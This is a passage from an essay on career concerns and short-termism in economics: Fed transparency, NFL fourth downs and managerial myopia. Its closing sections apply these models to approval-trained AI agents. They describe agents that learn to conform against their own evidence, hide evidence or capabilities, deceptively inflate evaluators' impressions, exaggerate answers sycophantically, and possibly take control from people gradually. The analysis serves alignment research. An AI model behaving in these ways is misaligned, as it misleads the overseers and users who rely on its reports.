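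Hansen and colleagues also looked at two parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members report on the state of the economy, having prepared in advance. After the change, newcomers' use of numbers in this part rose relative to veterans' by about half of the earlier average, and newcomers covered a wider range of topics. Hansen and colleagues take this as a sign that newcomers were working harder, as Holmstrom's model predicts.

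In the second part, Greenspan proposed a policy and the others responded, with less chance to prepare. Here newcomers became *less* active than veterans. Their questions fell by 52% of the earlier average and their statements by 34%, and they kept to fewer topics. Their choice of topics also suggests that they were slightly less likely to disagree with Greenspan.

So being watched seems to have had a good effect and a bad one. To find out which was larger, Hansen and colleagues measured influence by checking whether the topics a member raised came up later in other members' remarks. Newcomers' influence on Greenspan from one meeting to the next rose by 2% to 12% relative to veterans', depending on the method. They concluded that the benefit of better preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity.

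This conclusion is weaker than the evidence that behaviour changed, because a newcomer who correctly guessed what Greenspan would want to talk about next would also score as influential. The evidence on preparation was checked by repeating the analysis with a false date for the change, October 1990, when nothing relevant had happened. Newcomers' use of numbers in the first part rose by 47.5% with the false date, against 48.1% with the real one. The false-date estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant, and most of the other checks found no problem, but an effect of nearly the same size at the wrong date casts some doubt on the result. The evidence on conformity is also incomplete, since an earlier hand-coded record of who disagreed with Greenspan showed no significant difference between newcomers and veterans.

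Hansen and colleagues suggest publishing the prepared part of a debate and keeping the spontaneous part private. The Bank of England already does something similar. Members of its interest-rate committee argue freely on the first day of a meeting and mostly read out prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day only, eight years after each meeting.

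Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, tried to estimate whether the committee's recommendations got better or worse. They classified 5,570 recommendations from 1970 to 2008 as favouring either tighter or looser policy. Before publication, governors, who work at the Fed's headquarters in Washington, disagreed with the chairman's proposal 29% of the time. Publication reduced that rate by about ten percentage points, but reduced the rate for presidents of the Fed's regional banks by only about four.

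The authors think this was mostly not harmful conformism. In their model, each member has some information about the economy, a personal bias towards tight or loose policy, and a desire to look like an expert. Members who wanted to look like experts hid their biases, which did more good than conformity did harm. Overall, career concerns made recommendations moderately more likely to be right, improving them in recessions but worsening them in booms.

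Nobody knows for certain what the right recommendation was, so the model infers it from economic forecasts and the pattern of members' recommendations. It also assumes that a true expert always gets it right. If most members had made the same mistake, the model might well have counted it as the correct answer.

Publication also made the regional presidents pay more attention to unemployment in their own districts. In the model, this attention is a source of error. The presidents probably had a local audience to satisfy as well as a national one, and whose approval they sought seems to have mattered as much as any general preference for caution.

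### Fourth down

American football coaches make risky choices in public every week. A team gets four attempts, called downs, to advance ten yards. On the fourth, it can kick the ball, often by punting it far down the field to the other team, or it can "go for it" and try to gain the remaining yards. If the attempt fails, the other team gets the ball there.

In *Do Firms Maximize?* (2006), the economist David Romer worked out when American football teams should go for it on fourth down instead of kicking. He used plays from the first quarters of National Football League games in the 1998 to 2000 seasons to estimate the value of having the ball at each point on the field. Teams went for it so rarely that he had to estimate their chances of success from third-down plays. His analysis favoured going for it in 1,068 cases, but teams kicked in 959 of them. In the 1,604 cases where it favoured kicking,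 they went for it nine times. He estimated that better choices would have won a team about one extra game every three seasons.

Coaches know things that the data leave out, such as which players are injured, but that knowledge should sometimes favour going for it, and nearly all the errors were in the cautious direction. Fear of blame is an obvious explanation, since a failed fourth-down attempt looks like the coach's fault, whereas people tend to blame the players for a defeat after a sensible-looking punt. However, Romer could not rule out that coaches had misjudged the odds.

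Coaches have since become much bolder. Teams went for it on roughly one in eight fourth downs in 2017 and one in five in 2021. Statistical advice had become respectable by then, partly because of the Philadelphia Eagles. Their coach consulted analysts and went for it at two crucial moments on the way to winning the Super Bowl in February 2018.

Coaches may have stopped playing safe partly because the people judging them came to understand the numbers. A published calculation makes an unconventional choice legible, so an owner can see that a failed attempt was still a good decision. But coaches could read the calculations too, so they may just have learned that they had been wrong. Teams also got better at moving the ball, which makes going for it more attractive, and owners who liked statistics may have hired coaches who agreed with them.

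Comparing coaches with more and less job security could separate these explanations. If fear of blame was the problem, coaches with safe jobs should have gone for it more often in the early years, and the others should have caught up once critics knew the odds. If coaches were mistaken about the odds, job security should have made little difference. The overall rise in attempts can't show which explanation is right. It also wouldn't prove that conformism had gone away, because a coach with a good private reason to punt may now be afraid to contradict the calculation.

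### What caution costs

Romer could measure how much worse the cautious choice was because football gave him thousands of similar decisions and a score that everybody accepts. In other fields, researchers can usually show that people respond to being judged, but they rarely know what those people would otherwise have done or how it would have turned out.

The indirect evidence on the harm from playing safe is mixed. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, found that stock analysts' bold forecasts were more accurate than their herding ones, and concluded that bold forecasts contain more of what analysts privately know. This suggests that conformism loses useful information. But analysts with better information have more reason to be bold, and those who made bold forecasts tended to have been more accurate in the past. A cautious analyst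 would therefore not necessarily become more accurate by imitating them.

The economists Lamont studied showed the opposite pattern, as their bolder forecasts were worse. Chevalier and Ellison report weak evidence that young fund managers earned better returns than older ones, despite holding more conventional portfolios.

An expert's own accuracy can hide the harm done by playing safe. A forecaster who copies the consensus often becomes more accurate, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out in an average. But a forecaster who only copies adds no new information to the consensus, and if everyone did the same, it would soon stop being useful.

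## What do firms lose when managers are judged on early results?

Managers can make bad decisions because they are judged before the results are known. Spending on research, staff training and customer loyalty pays off years later, but shareholders put a price on the company every day. Economists call it short-termism, or managerial myopia, when a manager gives up later value to improve results that people see early.

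Many economists used to dismiss this worry because they expected investors to notice short-sighted decisions. If a company cancelled a good research project to report higher profits, they argued, its share price should fall, so a manager who cared about the share price should invest well. Michael Jensen, a financial economist, wrote in 1986 that managers are short-sighted mainly when they care too little about the share price, for example because they own few shares and earn bonuses for accounting profits.

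### Why it doesn't help that investors see through it

*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) showed that the argument fails even if investors are perfectly rational. In Stein's model, a manager can raise this year's earnings at the expense of later ones by skipping investments that outsiders cannot see. Investors use current earnings to predict future earnings, so higher reported earnings raise the share price.

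Suppose a manager puts a weight of 0.2 on today's share price and 0.8 on the company's final value. The price rises by 4 for each extra unit of reported earnings, because investors expect good years to follow good years. Inflating earnings by b destroys 0.25b² of final value. The damage grows faster than b because the manager gives up the least valuable projects first and then has to start on better ones. He chooses b to maximise

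0.2 × 4b − 0.8 × 0.25b² = 0.8b − 0.2b²

so he chooses b = 2, and the company loses 0.25 × 2² = 1.

Investors can do the same calculation, so they subtract 2 from whatever the company reports, and the inflation gains the manager nothing. But if he stopped inflating, they would still subtract 2, and the price would fall by 8. He would lose 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 through the share price and gain only 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 through the final value, so he keeps inflating. Everyone would be better off if he could credibly promise not to inflate, but once investors believed him, he could gain 0.8 by breaking the promise. Stein compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma. It also resembles the rat race in Holmstrom's model of career concerns, except that the manager's hard work in that model produces something.

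In this example the loss depends heavily on how much the manager cares about today's price. If the weight on the price rises from a fifth to a third, he inflates by 4 instead of 2 and destroys four times as much value. If the weight stays at a fifth but the price moves by only 2 per unit of earnings, he inflates by 1 and destroys a quarter as much.

Stein's own formula gives the return h that a hidden investment must promise before the manager will make it:

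1 + h = (1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r)

Here r is the return shareholders require, π is the fraction of the manager's shares that he will sell at today's price, and α is the weight investors give to the latest earnings when they predict future ones. Suppose r is 10%, α is 0.5, and the manager expects to sell 2% of his shares. Then h is about 23%, so he will turn down a hidden investment that returns 20%, even though his shareholders require only 10%.

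The result depends on investors not seeing the investment. A new factory shows up in a company's accounts, but extra attention to clients looks like an ordinary running cost, and a low price meant to win customers for life looks like a poor profit margin. So we would expect managers under pressure to cut the least legible investments first. Stein pointed out that this makes his theory hard to test, because the investments researchers can measure most easily are the ones managers have least reason to cut.

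The theory also predicts less pressure where current earnings are a poor guide to the future. A biotechnology start-up can lose money for years without alarming investors, since its value depends on a product that doesn't exist yet. A money manager told Stein that analysts who cover such companies joke that they don't worry about current earnings until they turn positive. Jensen had cited the high share prices of start-ups as evidence that the stock market doesn't discourage long-term investment, but on Stein's account those prices show little about mature companies.

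Stein also describes a company whose investments seemed to depend on what its accounts would show. In 1980 Analog Devices, a semiconductor manufacturer, began buying stakes in small high-technology firms, whose losses did not appear in its own income statement. In 1985 a change in accounting standards forced it to report those losses. Its new investments in such firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while its in-house research budget kept growing. That fits the theory, though promising start-ups may simply have become scarcer.

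### How the same pressure can cause over-investment

A manager may prefer quick results even without hidden spending. In a 1985 model by M. P. Narayanan, employers are still learning how able a manager is. He favours projects that pay off early because they raise his reputation, and so his pay, sooner. This preference is weaker for managers with long contracts or long track records. Like the models that predict conformism, this is a career-concerns model, but the manager's choice affects when evidence about him arrives.

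In their 1993 paper *Do Short-Term Objectives Lead to Under- or Overinvestment in Long-Term Projects?*, Lucian Bebchuk and Lars Stole found that managers invest too little when investors can't observe how much a company invests, as in Stein's model. If investors can observe the amount but not how productive the investment will be, managers invest too much.

Suppose, for example, a company that spends I on research gains θI − I²/2 in value, where θ is 6 if its prospects are good and 4 if they are poor. A strong company then does best to spend 6, which adds 18 to its value, and a weak one does best to spend 4, which adds 8. Investors see the budget but not the prospects, and managers care equally about today's price and final value. If investors treated a budget of 6 as proof of good prospects, the weak company's manager would copy it. The company's shares would sell as if its research were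 worth 18 when it was worth 6, and the average of 12 is more than the 8 he would get by spending 4. The strong company can make copying unattractive only by raising its budget to 8, which reduces the value of its research from 18 to 16.

The strong company wastes money to show that it is strong, much as Prendergast and Stole's newcomers exaggerate their information to look like fast learners. Research budgets combine both kinds of hidden information, since companies publish the total but investors can't easily judge what it will yield. We therefore can't determine from theory alone whether stock market pressure raises or lowers research spending, and a large research budget at a listed company doesn't prove that its managers take the long view.

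### What executives admit to

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed financial executives at 401 firms, and 78% said they would give up economic value for smooth earnings. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, report that 80% of executives in the same survey said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target.

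Most of these executives thought they were doing the right thing. They believed that investors punish even a small earnings miss severely, because investors assume that a company that can't find another cent or two per share is hiding something worse. Since other companies do find the extra cents, a manager who doesn't looks bad. This is quite close to Stein's trap, although many executives also believed that investors overreact, which investors in Stein's model never do.

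Only 10.4% of the people approached replied to the survey, and Graham and colleagues acknowledge that beliefs don't always match actions and that executives may repeat what they learned at business school. But people rarely invent discreditable things about themselves, so the 78% is hard to dismiss entirely. The survey is much less informative about how much value companies lose. Executives spoke of small or moderate sacrifices. *Value destruction and financial reporting decisions*, by the same three researchers, nevertheless concludes that companies striving to hit earnings targets destroy more value than the high-profile frauds of the period did. That could be true if very many companies make small sacrifices, but executives' answers about what they are willing to sacrifice are a weak basis for estimating the total loss.

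### Listed and private companies

To measure the effect on actual investment, researchers need to know what a company would have done without the pressure. In *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2014) used private companies as the comparison, on the grounds that their owners usually run them or watch them closely and can't easily sell. The study matched American listed companies with private ones of similar size in the same industry between 2001 and 2011.

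The private companies increased their fixed assets, such as buildings and equipment, by an average of 6.8% of total assets a year, compared with 3.7% for the listed companies. The private companies also responded more to opportunities. When sales growth rose by ten percentage points, they raised investment by about 1.2% of assets, compared with 0.3% for listed companies.

Asker and colleagues found that the gap in responsiveness between listed and private companies depended on how strongly share prices in an industry react to earnings news. Where prices didn't react at all, listed companies responded to opportunities as much as private ones did. The stronger the reaction, the less responsive listed companies were, while the responsiveness of private companies didn't change. Stein's model explains this pattern. The gap might also arise because managers of listed companies are lazier or private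 owners are building empires, but laziness doesn't obviously explain why it would depend on how share prices react to earnings news.

One reason for caution is that the matched listed companies were mostly small, with 71% in the smallest tenth of the stock market by assets. The largest tenth of listed companies, which critics of short-termism usually have in mind, responded to opportunities more than the private companies in the sample did. Another reason is that the data left out research spending and mainly covered the visible kind of investment that Stein expected managers to sacrifice last. Asker and colleagues answer with a model in which managers under-invest even when investors see the spending, because investors don't know how much the company ought to spend. Bebchuk and Stole expected too much investment in a similar situation, so the theory could have accommodated either result.

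Evidence from tax returns points the other way. Laura Kawano, Elena Patel and Nirupama Rao report in *Do Public and Private Firms Invest Differently?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) that American listed companies devote 11 percentage points more of their investment to research and development than comparable private ones. That share rises by an average of 17 percentage points after a company lists and falls sharply when a company delists. Listed companies also invested more relative to their tangible assets, which suggests that their larger research share doesn't just reflect less investment in factories.

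However, listing brings cheaper capital as well as pressure, and Kawano and her co-authors say that companies may go public because they are about to expand their research. Asker and colleagues tried to remove that effect by studying companies that listed without raising new money. These companies invested more, and responded more to opportunities, in the five years before listing than afterwards. The two findings can both be right, since access to the stock market seems to help research overall, but the pressure may still hold investment below what the same company would choose if it had the capital without the pressure.

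### When the chief executive is about to sell

Edmans and colleagues compared each company with itself at different times. Companies often pay chief executives in shares and options that they can't sell until a set "vesting" date. Many executives sell some soon afterwards, so they care more than usual about the share price in that quarter. The company generally fixed the date years earlier, so the timing is unlikely to reflect how good the company's opportunities are now.

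The data cover 26,724 company-quarters from 2006 to 2010. When the value of vesting shares was one standard deviation higher, chief executives sold about $140,000 more stock in that quarter. Growth in research and capital spending fell by an annualised 0.2% of the company's assets, or about $1.8 million a year for a company of median size. That is 11% of the average rate of investment. The $1.8 million is a reduction in spending, not the value lost. If the abandoned projects would have been worth 10% more than they cost, shareholders would have lost $180,000.

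The abandoned projects may also have been bad ones, if chief executives usually overspend and an approaching share sale makes them more careful. Edmans and colleagues reasoned that a manager trying to be more efficient would improve other things too, but they found no change in operating costs relative to sales. They also found that companies were more likely to issue optimistic earnings guidance in these quarters, and that executives' share sales were concentrated just after it. Boards might instead have timed the vesting dates to coincide with a shortage of good projects, but the result held when the researchers counted only shares granted at least two years earlier.

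These checks make myopia the most likely explanation but don't prove it. A follow-up paper, *The long term consequences of short term incentives* (2019), acknowledges that it is hard to show that such cuts erode long-term value. The effect was generally weaker for younger chief executives. Career concerns made young fund managers more conventional, but they may have led young chief executives to protect long-term investment, presumably because they have more years left in which a company's decline could hurt them.

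### Pressure as discipline

The most complete attempt to estimate the cost of short-termism is Terry (2023), *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*. Terry starts with the profit forecasts that analysts publish for large American companies. Surprisingly few companies miss the forecast by a little, and many meet it exactly or beat it slightly, which suggests that companies in danger of missing act to avoid it.

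Terry compared companies that just met the forecast with companies that just missed it. Research spending grew 4.4 percentage points less at the companies that met it, and their growth in patents over the next four years was 23% lower. Capital spending growth did not clearly differ between the two groups. Accounting rules may explain the difference between research and capital spending, since companies must subtract research from profits immediately but can spread the cost of a building over many years. Top executives at companies that just met the forecast earned 3.6% more, and their chance of leaving within a year was 2.8 percentage points lower, compared with an average of 12.3%.

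These gaps don't measure what the pressure costs, as Terry acknowledges. Companies with large research budgets can trim them more easily, so stronger companies are over-represented among those that just meet the forecast. And when managers can't predict the year's profit precisely, they cut research more evenly to be safe, which makes the gap at the forecast smaller but the cost to the economy larger.

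Terry built a model of the whole economy and fitted it to company data. In the model, managers enjoy running big research programmes and would spend more on them than shareholders want, so boards penalise managers who miss the profit forecast. In the fitted model, managers act as if research cost 9% less than it does, and the penalty raises the cost they perceive by about 2.4%. Boards don't penalise misses more heavily because managers who expect a narrow miss make damaging last-minute cuts.

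If earnings pressure disappeared, the average company would be worth an estimated 1.25% less to its shareholders, because its manager would overspend. But economic growth would rise by an estimated 0.047 percentage points a year, and households would gain the equivalent of an estimated 1.1% increase in consumption. Research can be worthwhile for society even if it is unprofitable for the company doing it, because other companies learn from it and customers get some of the benefit.

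| What would change without earnings pressure | Main estimate | Range across Terry's other versions |
|---|---|---|
| Average company value | −1.25% | −0.44% to −1.71% |
| Household welfare, as consumption | +1.1% | +0.4% to +1.5% |
| Annual growth, percentage points | +0.047 | +0.018 to +0.060 |

An earlier draft of *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* estimated that short-termism lowers growth by 0.1 percentage points a year, about twice the published figure, which shows how much such estimates depend on the model.

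There is less reason to be confident that pressure benefits companies than that it slows growth. Boards in Terry's model choose whatever amount of pressure makes their company most valuable, including none, so the model could not have shown that pressure harms the average company. Terry also treats the clustering of profits around forecasts as a sign that managers need discipline, whereas in Stein's model the pressure comes from investors whether or not managers need it. Terry accepts that some of the pressure probably does arise the way Stein describes. If so, the discipline offsets less of the cost than the main estimate implies, and some companies may well lose on balance.

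### If short-termism is harmful, where is the damage?

Critics were accusing American companies of short-sightedness in the early 1980s, when Robert Hayes and William Abernathy wrote an influential article on the subject. Kaplan (2018) argues in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* that if the critics had been right, forty years of sacrificing the future would have reduced companies' profits by now, and it hasn't. In an essay for Chicago Booth, the business school where he teaches, Kaplan adds that thirty years of rising profits could fit the accusation only if companies had become short-sighted very recently.

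This is a strong argument against the claim that companies are ruining themselves, but a weak one against Stein's. In his model, managers borrow from next year's earnings every year, so profits are always somewhat lower than they could have been but don't fall over time. In the worked case the company loses 1 however long the game goes on, and if profits were rising for other reasons, the rise would hide the loss completely. Better evidence of the problem would be companies refusing investments that their shareholders would welcome. *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming More short term oriented* notes that surveys show companies demanding higher returns from new projects than their cost of capital seems to justify. Stein's formula predicts this, though demanding high returns may also be a sensible defence against managers who exaggerate what their projects will earn.

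The effect on the economy could also be too small to notice. If growth would have been 2.047% a year instead of 2%, output after forty years would be about 1.9% higher. A shortfall of that size would be worth a great deal of money, but we can't observe how the American economy would have grown otherwise. Profits are also a poor measure of the loss because, in Terry's model, it falls mainly on people outside the company.

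Evidence from companies that leave the stock market gives sceptics a better argument. If short-term pressure destroyed a lot of value, buyers could make money by taking companies private and managing them patiently. But Bharath, Dittmar and Sivadasan, in a 2014 study that Asker and colleagues cite as contrary evidence, found no sign that American manufacturers became more productive after going private. Many of these deals leave the company with a lot of debt, which creates other pressures, and a patient owner might improve things that productivity doesn't measure. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that typical companies were losing a large part of their value to short-termism.

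## Do these models apply to an AI that has no career?

Much of the theory behind these models needs only an agent who knows things that the person handing out the rewards doesn't know, so it could apply to an AI agent in training. There is still reason to doubt that it does, because the models describe people with a job or money at stake, such as a fund manager who could lose the fund or a chief executive who may be about to sell shares. An AI agent in training has no salary and no next employer.

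### From reputation to reward

The parts of a career-concerns model correspond to parts of approval-based training roughly like this:

| Career-concerns model | Approval-based training |
|---|---|
| Reputation | Reward |
| The labour market | The evaluator, or a reward model that predicts evaluators' judgements |
| The expert's private signal | What the agent has read or worked out and the evaluator has not |
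| Choosing what will look good | Training that strengthens whatever scored well |
| The rest of the career | The weight γ on later rewards |

The biggest difference is how the behaviour arises. A human forecaster shades a forecast because he expects to suffer for an odd one. An agent can learn to do the same without expecting anything, because if it sometimes proposes the usual action against its own evidence, and those attempts score higher, training makes them more common. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) make the same point in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* about agents that misbehave only when nobody is checking. Selection can produce this behaviour even in an agent that understands nothing about its situation. On one of their readings, an AI's "preferences" are just shorthand for consistent behaviour, and conformism requires preferences only in that sense.

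Unlike strategy, selection can only strengthen what the agent has already tried. An agent may never try an elaborate deception, but it will frequently propose the conventional action.

AI agents also have plenty of private information. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) lists three sources. An agent has read material that its supervisor hasn't, its behaviour depends on billions of parameters that nobody can easily interpret, and its supervisor may never see its reasoning. A supervisor with enough time could check the first by reading the same files, but the other two are much harder to check.

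### Conformism without any wish to look able

In the earlier choice between actions A and B, A is right with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. This time the agent is an AI whose evidence points to the right action three times out of four. The evaluator sees only which action the agent proposes and doesn't judge the agent's ability. The reward is the probability the evaluator gives to that action being right.

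Suppose the agent follows its evidence and the evaluator knows this. The agent then proposes A in 60% of cases and is right to do so in 52.5% of all cases, so a careful evaluator who sees A proposed should believe it is right with probability 0.525/0.60 = 0.875. The agent proposes B in the other 40% and is right to do so in 22.5% of all cases, so the probability for B is 0.225/0.40 = 0.5625.

When the evidence points to B, B is right with probability 0.5625 and A with probability 0.4375. But the evaluator can't see the evidence, so proposing A still earns a reward of 0.875. Training therefore teaches the agent to propose A whatever the evidence, and its accuracy falls from 0.75 to 0.70, as it did for Prat's experts. The evaluator will eventually notice and lower the reward for A to 0.70, but the agent will keep proposing A because an occasional proposal of B would still earn only 0.5625.

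If the evaluator can verify the evidence for B, B earns 0.5625 and A earns 0.4375, so the agent learns to follow its evidence. An explanation that the evaluator can't verify makes no difference, because an agent with evidence for B can propose A, say that its evidence points to A, and earn 0.875.

Even being able to prove its case for B may not be enough, because the agent could withhold the evidence and propose A. Bergemann and colleagues similarly assume that an AI can hide its capabilities but not fake them. The evaluator therefore has to either see the evidence whether or not the agent offers it, or treat a proposal of A without proof as a sign that the evidence points to B.

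The gap narrows but does not close if the evaluator trusts the agent more. An evaluator who believed the agent's evidence was right 95% of the time would give A 0.98 and B 0.89. One who ignored the evidence would give A 0.7 and B 0.3.

As with human experts, the direction can reverse if the agent makes different mistakes. Suppose it misses half the cases in which B is right but never sees evidence for B that isn't there. B then gets a reward of 1 and A gets 0.82, so training pushes the agent to propose B without evidence. An evaluator who adjusted to this would lower B's reward, and the exaggeration would stop growing once the agent proposed B in about one in twenty of the cases where it had no evidence for it. Labour markets do keep adjusting, but a reward model that developers trained once and never updated would keep giving B a reward of 1, and the agent would end up proposing B every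 time and being right 30% of the time.

### What a developer can do that an employer cannot

A developer writes the AI's reward rule, whereas Holmstrom's employers can't decide what the market will conclude about a manager. The developer's control over the rule removes some of the reasons for caution.

Standard reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so an agent is not averse to risk unless its reward makes it so. Holmstrom's cautious manager preferred a project that revealed little about his talent to one that revealed a lot. An agent whose reward was the evaluator's belief in its talent would average 0.5 on either project and have no reason to prefer one. But it would prefer the uninformative project if its reward rose more slowly as the belief got higher. If the reward were the square root of the belief, for example, the agent would average 0.71 on the uninformative project and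 0.63 on the informative one. A reward model's scores may not rise evenly with an evaluator's confidence, so developers could introduce this caution by accident.

A developer can also choose how far ahead an agent is trained to seek approval. In Prendergast and Stole's model, old-timers refuse to change their plans because a change would discredit their earlier judgement. An agent that learns from each step separately gains nothing by protecting the approval it received for earlier steps, although an evaluator who dislikes changes of plan could still teach it to avoid them.

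Developers can also rerun an agent. In the two-action case, an agent that follows its evidence proposes B 40% of the time, and a conformist never does. A developer could run a few thousand cases and count how often the agent proposes B, or plant evidence for B and see whether the proposal changes. Researchers who studied the Federal Reserve, by contrast, had only one policy change to work with.

Bergemann and colleagues add that rewards for an AI are free and can be as large as the designer likes. An employer has to pay for more effort. But larger rewards don't solve the two-action case, because multiplying both rewards by a thousand leaves A ahead. If the reward depends only on the action, the designer can set just two rewards, and training favours the action with the larger one whatever the evidence was. Making them equal gives the agent no reason to follow its evidence or to ignore it.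 As Bergemann and colleagues point out, a reward can't reflect differences in the action or the world that the evaluator can't detect, and approval-based training leaves out most of the information about the world.

In one of these models, rewards based on actions alone can work very well. The agent wants its action to match the world, apart from a bias that makes it aim, say, 0.3 too high. A reward that falls steadily as the action rises can cancel the bias exactly. This works because the agent already cares about getting the answer right. An agent whose behaviour came entirely from approval would not care about that. Real AI models have already had a great deal of other training before this kind begins, so they may well have some tendency to pick the action their evidence supports, and approval would then have to overcome it.

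The same model shows that when the evaluator is biased too, finer control helps only if the evaluator's judgement is better than the agent's tendencies. Suppose a monitor knows the agent's bias but prefers actions that are 0.1 too high. If the monitor can only let the agent act freely or impose a fixed default, it lets the agent act, and the human's loss is 0.3² = 0.09. If the monitor can set the rewards, it steers the agent to the monitor's preferred action, and the loss falls to 0.1² = 0.01. But with an unbiased agent, the loss would be zero if the agent acted freely and still 0.01 if the monitor set the rewards.

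### Paying to be seen

The closest formal result about AI systems is about agents that waste effort proving they did well. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study RLHF when the evaluator sees only part of what happened. Training then maximises how good the agent's behaviour looks to the evaluator on average, which may differ from how good it is.

They proved that if these two standards favour different behaviour, the agent that RLHF produces must have at least one of two faults. In *deceptive inflation*, it makes the evaluator overestimate its work more than the best agent would. In *overjustification*, it makes the evaluator underestimate its work less than the best agent would, but does worse work. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who has an hour a week with an adviser. The student could explain last week's work in fifteen minutes and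 spend the rest planning, but instead goes through every detail, so the adviser is better informed but the research suffers because there is no time left to plan next steps.

In one of their examples, an agent has installed the programming language Python and may also install NumPy, a mathematics package. Python alone is worth 1 to the user and both together are worth 6, but a failed attempt at NumPy reduces the total to 0. Attempts succeed half the time. By default, the log records only failures. The agent can switch on a longer log that also records success, but this extra record annoys the user and lowers the value of a successful attempt by, say, 1. Attempting NumPy is then worth 3 on average with the default log and 2.5 with the longer one, while stopping after Python is worth 1.

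The evaluator sees only the log. If the log doesn't mention NumPy, either the quiet installation worked or the agent never tried it. A sceptical evaluator who thinks there is a 10% chance the installation worked will score that log at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5. Stopping therefore earns 1.5, a quiet attempt earns 0.75 and the long log earns 2.5. The agent learns to use the long log, and the user loses 0.5.

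A trusting evaluator does more damage. If he thinks there is a 90% chance that NumPy is there, he scores the silent log at 5.5, so the agent learns to stop after Python and collect that score. The user then gets 1 instead of 3. The agent switches to stopping when the evaluator's estimate reaches 30%. No level of trust makes the quiet attempt score highest, because it looks the same as stopping when it succeeds and worse when it fails.

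Overjustification is a clear case of an agent choosing a more legible but inferior action. The action need not be conventional, though, and the evaluator's mistake comes from a gap in the log, not from unfamiliarity. The experiments used simulated evaluators and tiny installation problems, so they confirm the mechanism but provide little evidence of how large the effect is. When Lang and colleagues changed the learning procedure to account for what the evaluator couldn't see, it found the best action in three of four test cases.

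They also point out that the problem would disappear if the evaluator knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly about it. In the two-action case the evaluator did both, yet the agent still learned to conform, because ordinary training compares single proposals while the evaluator's standards stay fixed, and proposing A is then always worth more. The result would change if training compared whole patterns of behaviour and the evaluator were told about each one before scoring. Training would then choose an agent that follows its evidence, which earns 0.6 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.5625 = 0.75 on average, over a known conformist, which earns only 0.70. Stein's managers faced a similar problem.

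### AI products do have reputations

An agent in training has no career, but the company selling it has a reputation to protect and can train the model with that in mind. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (2025) notes that benchmarks and word of mouth already separate leading models from laggards, and that one agent can work many jobs at once because people can copy it.

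Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, work out what such a company would do. A user asks an assistant for an estimate without knowing how reliable the assistant is on that topic. An honest assistant starts from what the user already believes and moves a fraction β of the way towards its own evidence, where β is higher if the evidence is more precise. Reliable assistants therefore give answers further from the user's belief, and a company that wants a less reliable assistant to pass for a reliable one should make it exaggerate.

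Suppose the company advertises a β of 0.8 but the assistant achieves only 0.5 on this topic. If the user never checks, the company does best when the assistant multiplies the difference between its honest answer and the user's belief by √(0.8/0.5), or about 1.26. An honest difference of 10 then becomes 12.6. Even if the user checks every answer, the company does best with a difference of 10.9.

The direction can change if users check surprising answers much more often than expected ones. Checks hurt the weaker assistant because its answers tend to be further from the truth, so keeping some answers close to what the user believes is an advantage. Cheng and Reshidi get this result with no reward for agreement and no direct penalty for being checked. An evaluator who approves familiar proposals with little scrutiny but investigates strange ones could therefore encourage conventional proposals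 without preferring them. The result is theoretical and assumes the user knows how the company has told the assistant to report.

Having a judge choose between two answers may reduce pandering. In Hörner and Onuchic (2026), *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, one chatbot knows the truth, another is bluffing, and each is rewarded only if the judge picks it. The judge has rough knowledge that rules out some answers. If she tosses a coin when both answers are plausible, moderate answers do better because they are more often plausible, so pandering returns. But if she favours the more extreme of two plausible answers, the informed chatbot does best by telling the truth. Most people's instinct would be quite different. The paper also assumes that exactly one chatbot is informed, whereas RLHF often compares two answers from the same model, which may both be bluffs.

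### Is agency theory reassuring?

Paul Christiano and the economist Robin Hanson have disagreed publicly about what economics can tell us about AI agents. Christiano described a future in which AI systems become very good at pursuing whatever can be measured and gradually take control away from people. Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this didn't fit what economists know about agents, meaning people you pay to act for you. Agents can earn "agency rents", extra gains they make because you can't see everything they know and do. Economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, and so as clever as possible, yet the rents in these models are typically modest. Hanson doubted that a twelve-year-old monarch would be better off with less intelligent advisers, and thought that anyone who expects AI to be radically different has to show why.

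Critics answered that the models usually assume the employer knows every action the agent could take, which excludes an agent that does something harmful nobody had thought of. Economists have also rarely modelled employers who reason less well than their agents, and small changes in the assumptions can reverse the results. Christiano's scenario doesn't depend on unusually large rents, since ordinary ones could add up until AI systems had most of the influence. Hanson thought the complaint about assumptions could apply to any theory.

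The gap in intelligence matters less to the narrower question of conformism than the critics suggest. The evaluator in the two-action case reasons perfectly but can't see the evidence, so it still ends up with a conformist agent. The point about unknown actions is more serious. That evaluator knows that B exists and how often it is right, which wasn't true of the experts who first saw AlphaGo's Move 37. We can therefore learn much more from the models about options that evaluators know and undervalue than about ones they have never considered.

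Hanson distinguishes an agent's rents from "agency failure", where you get less of what you want even if the agent gains nothing extra. A conformist AI is a failure of this kind, so modest rents are little reassurance here either. He also lists poor information about outcomes among the things that make agents harder to manage, and approval-based training by design does without that information.

### What short-sighted training costs

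The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has asked economists to work on such problems. In its research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, AISI points out that economists usually take an agent's preferences as given, whereas developers can change an AI's preferences through training. AISI also asks how making an agent myopic, with γ at or near zero, affects the tradeoff between usability and safety, which here means that the agent doesn't seek power. MONA is one form of myopic training, with the evaluator's forecast added.

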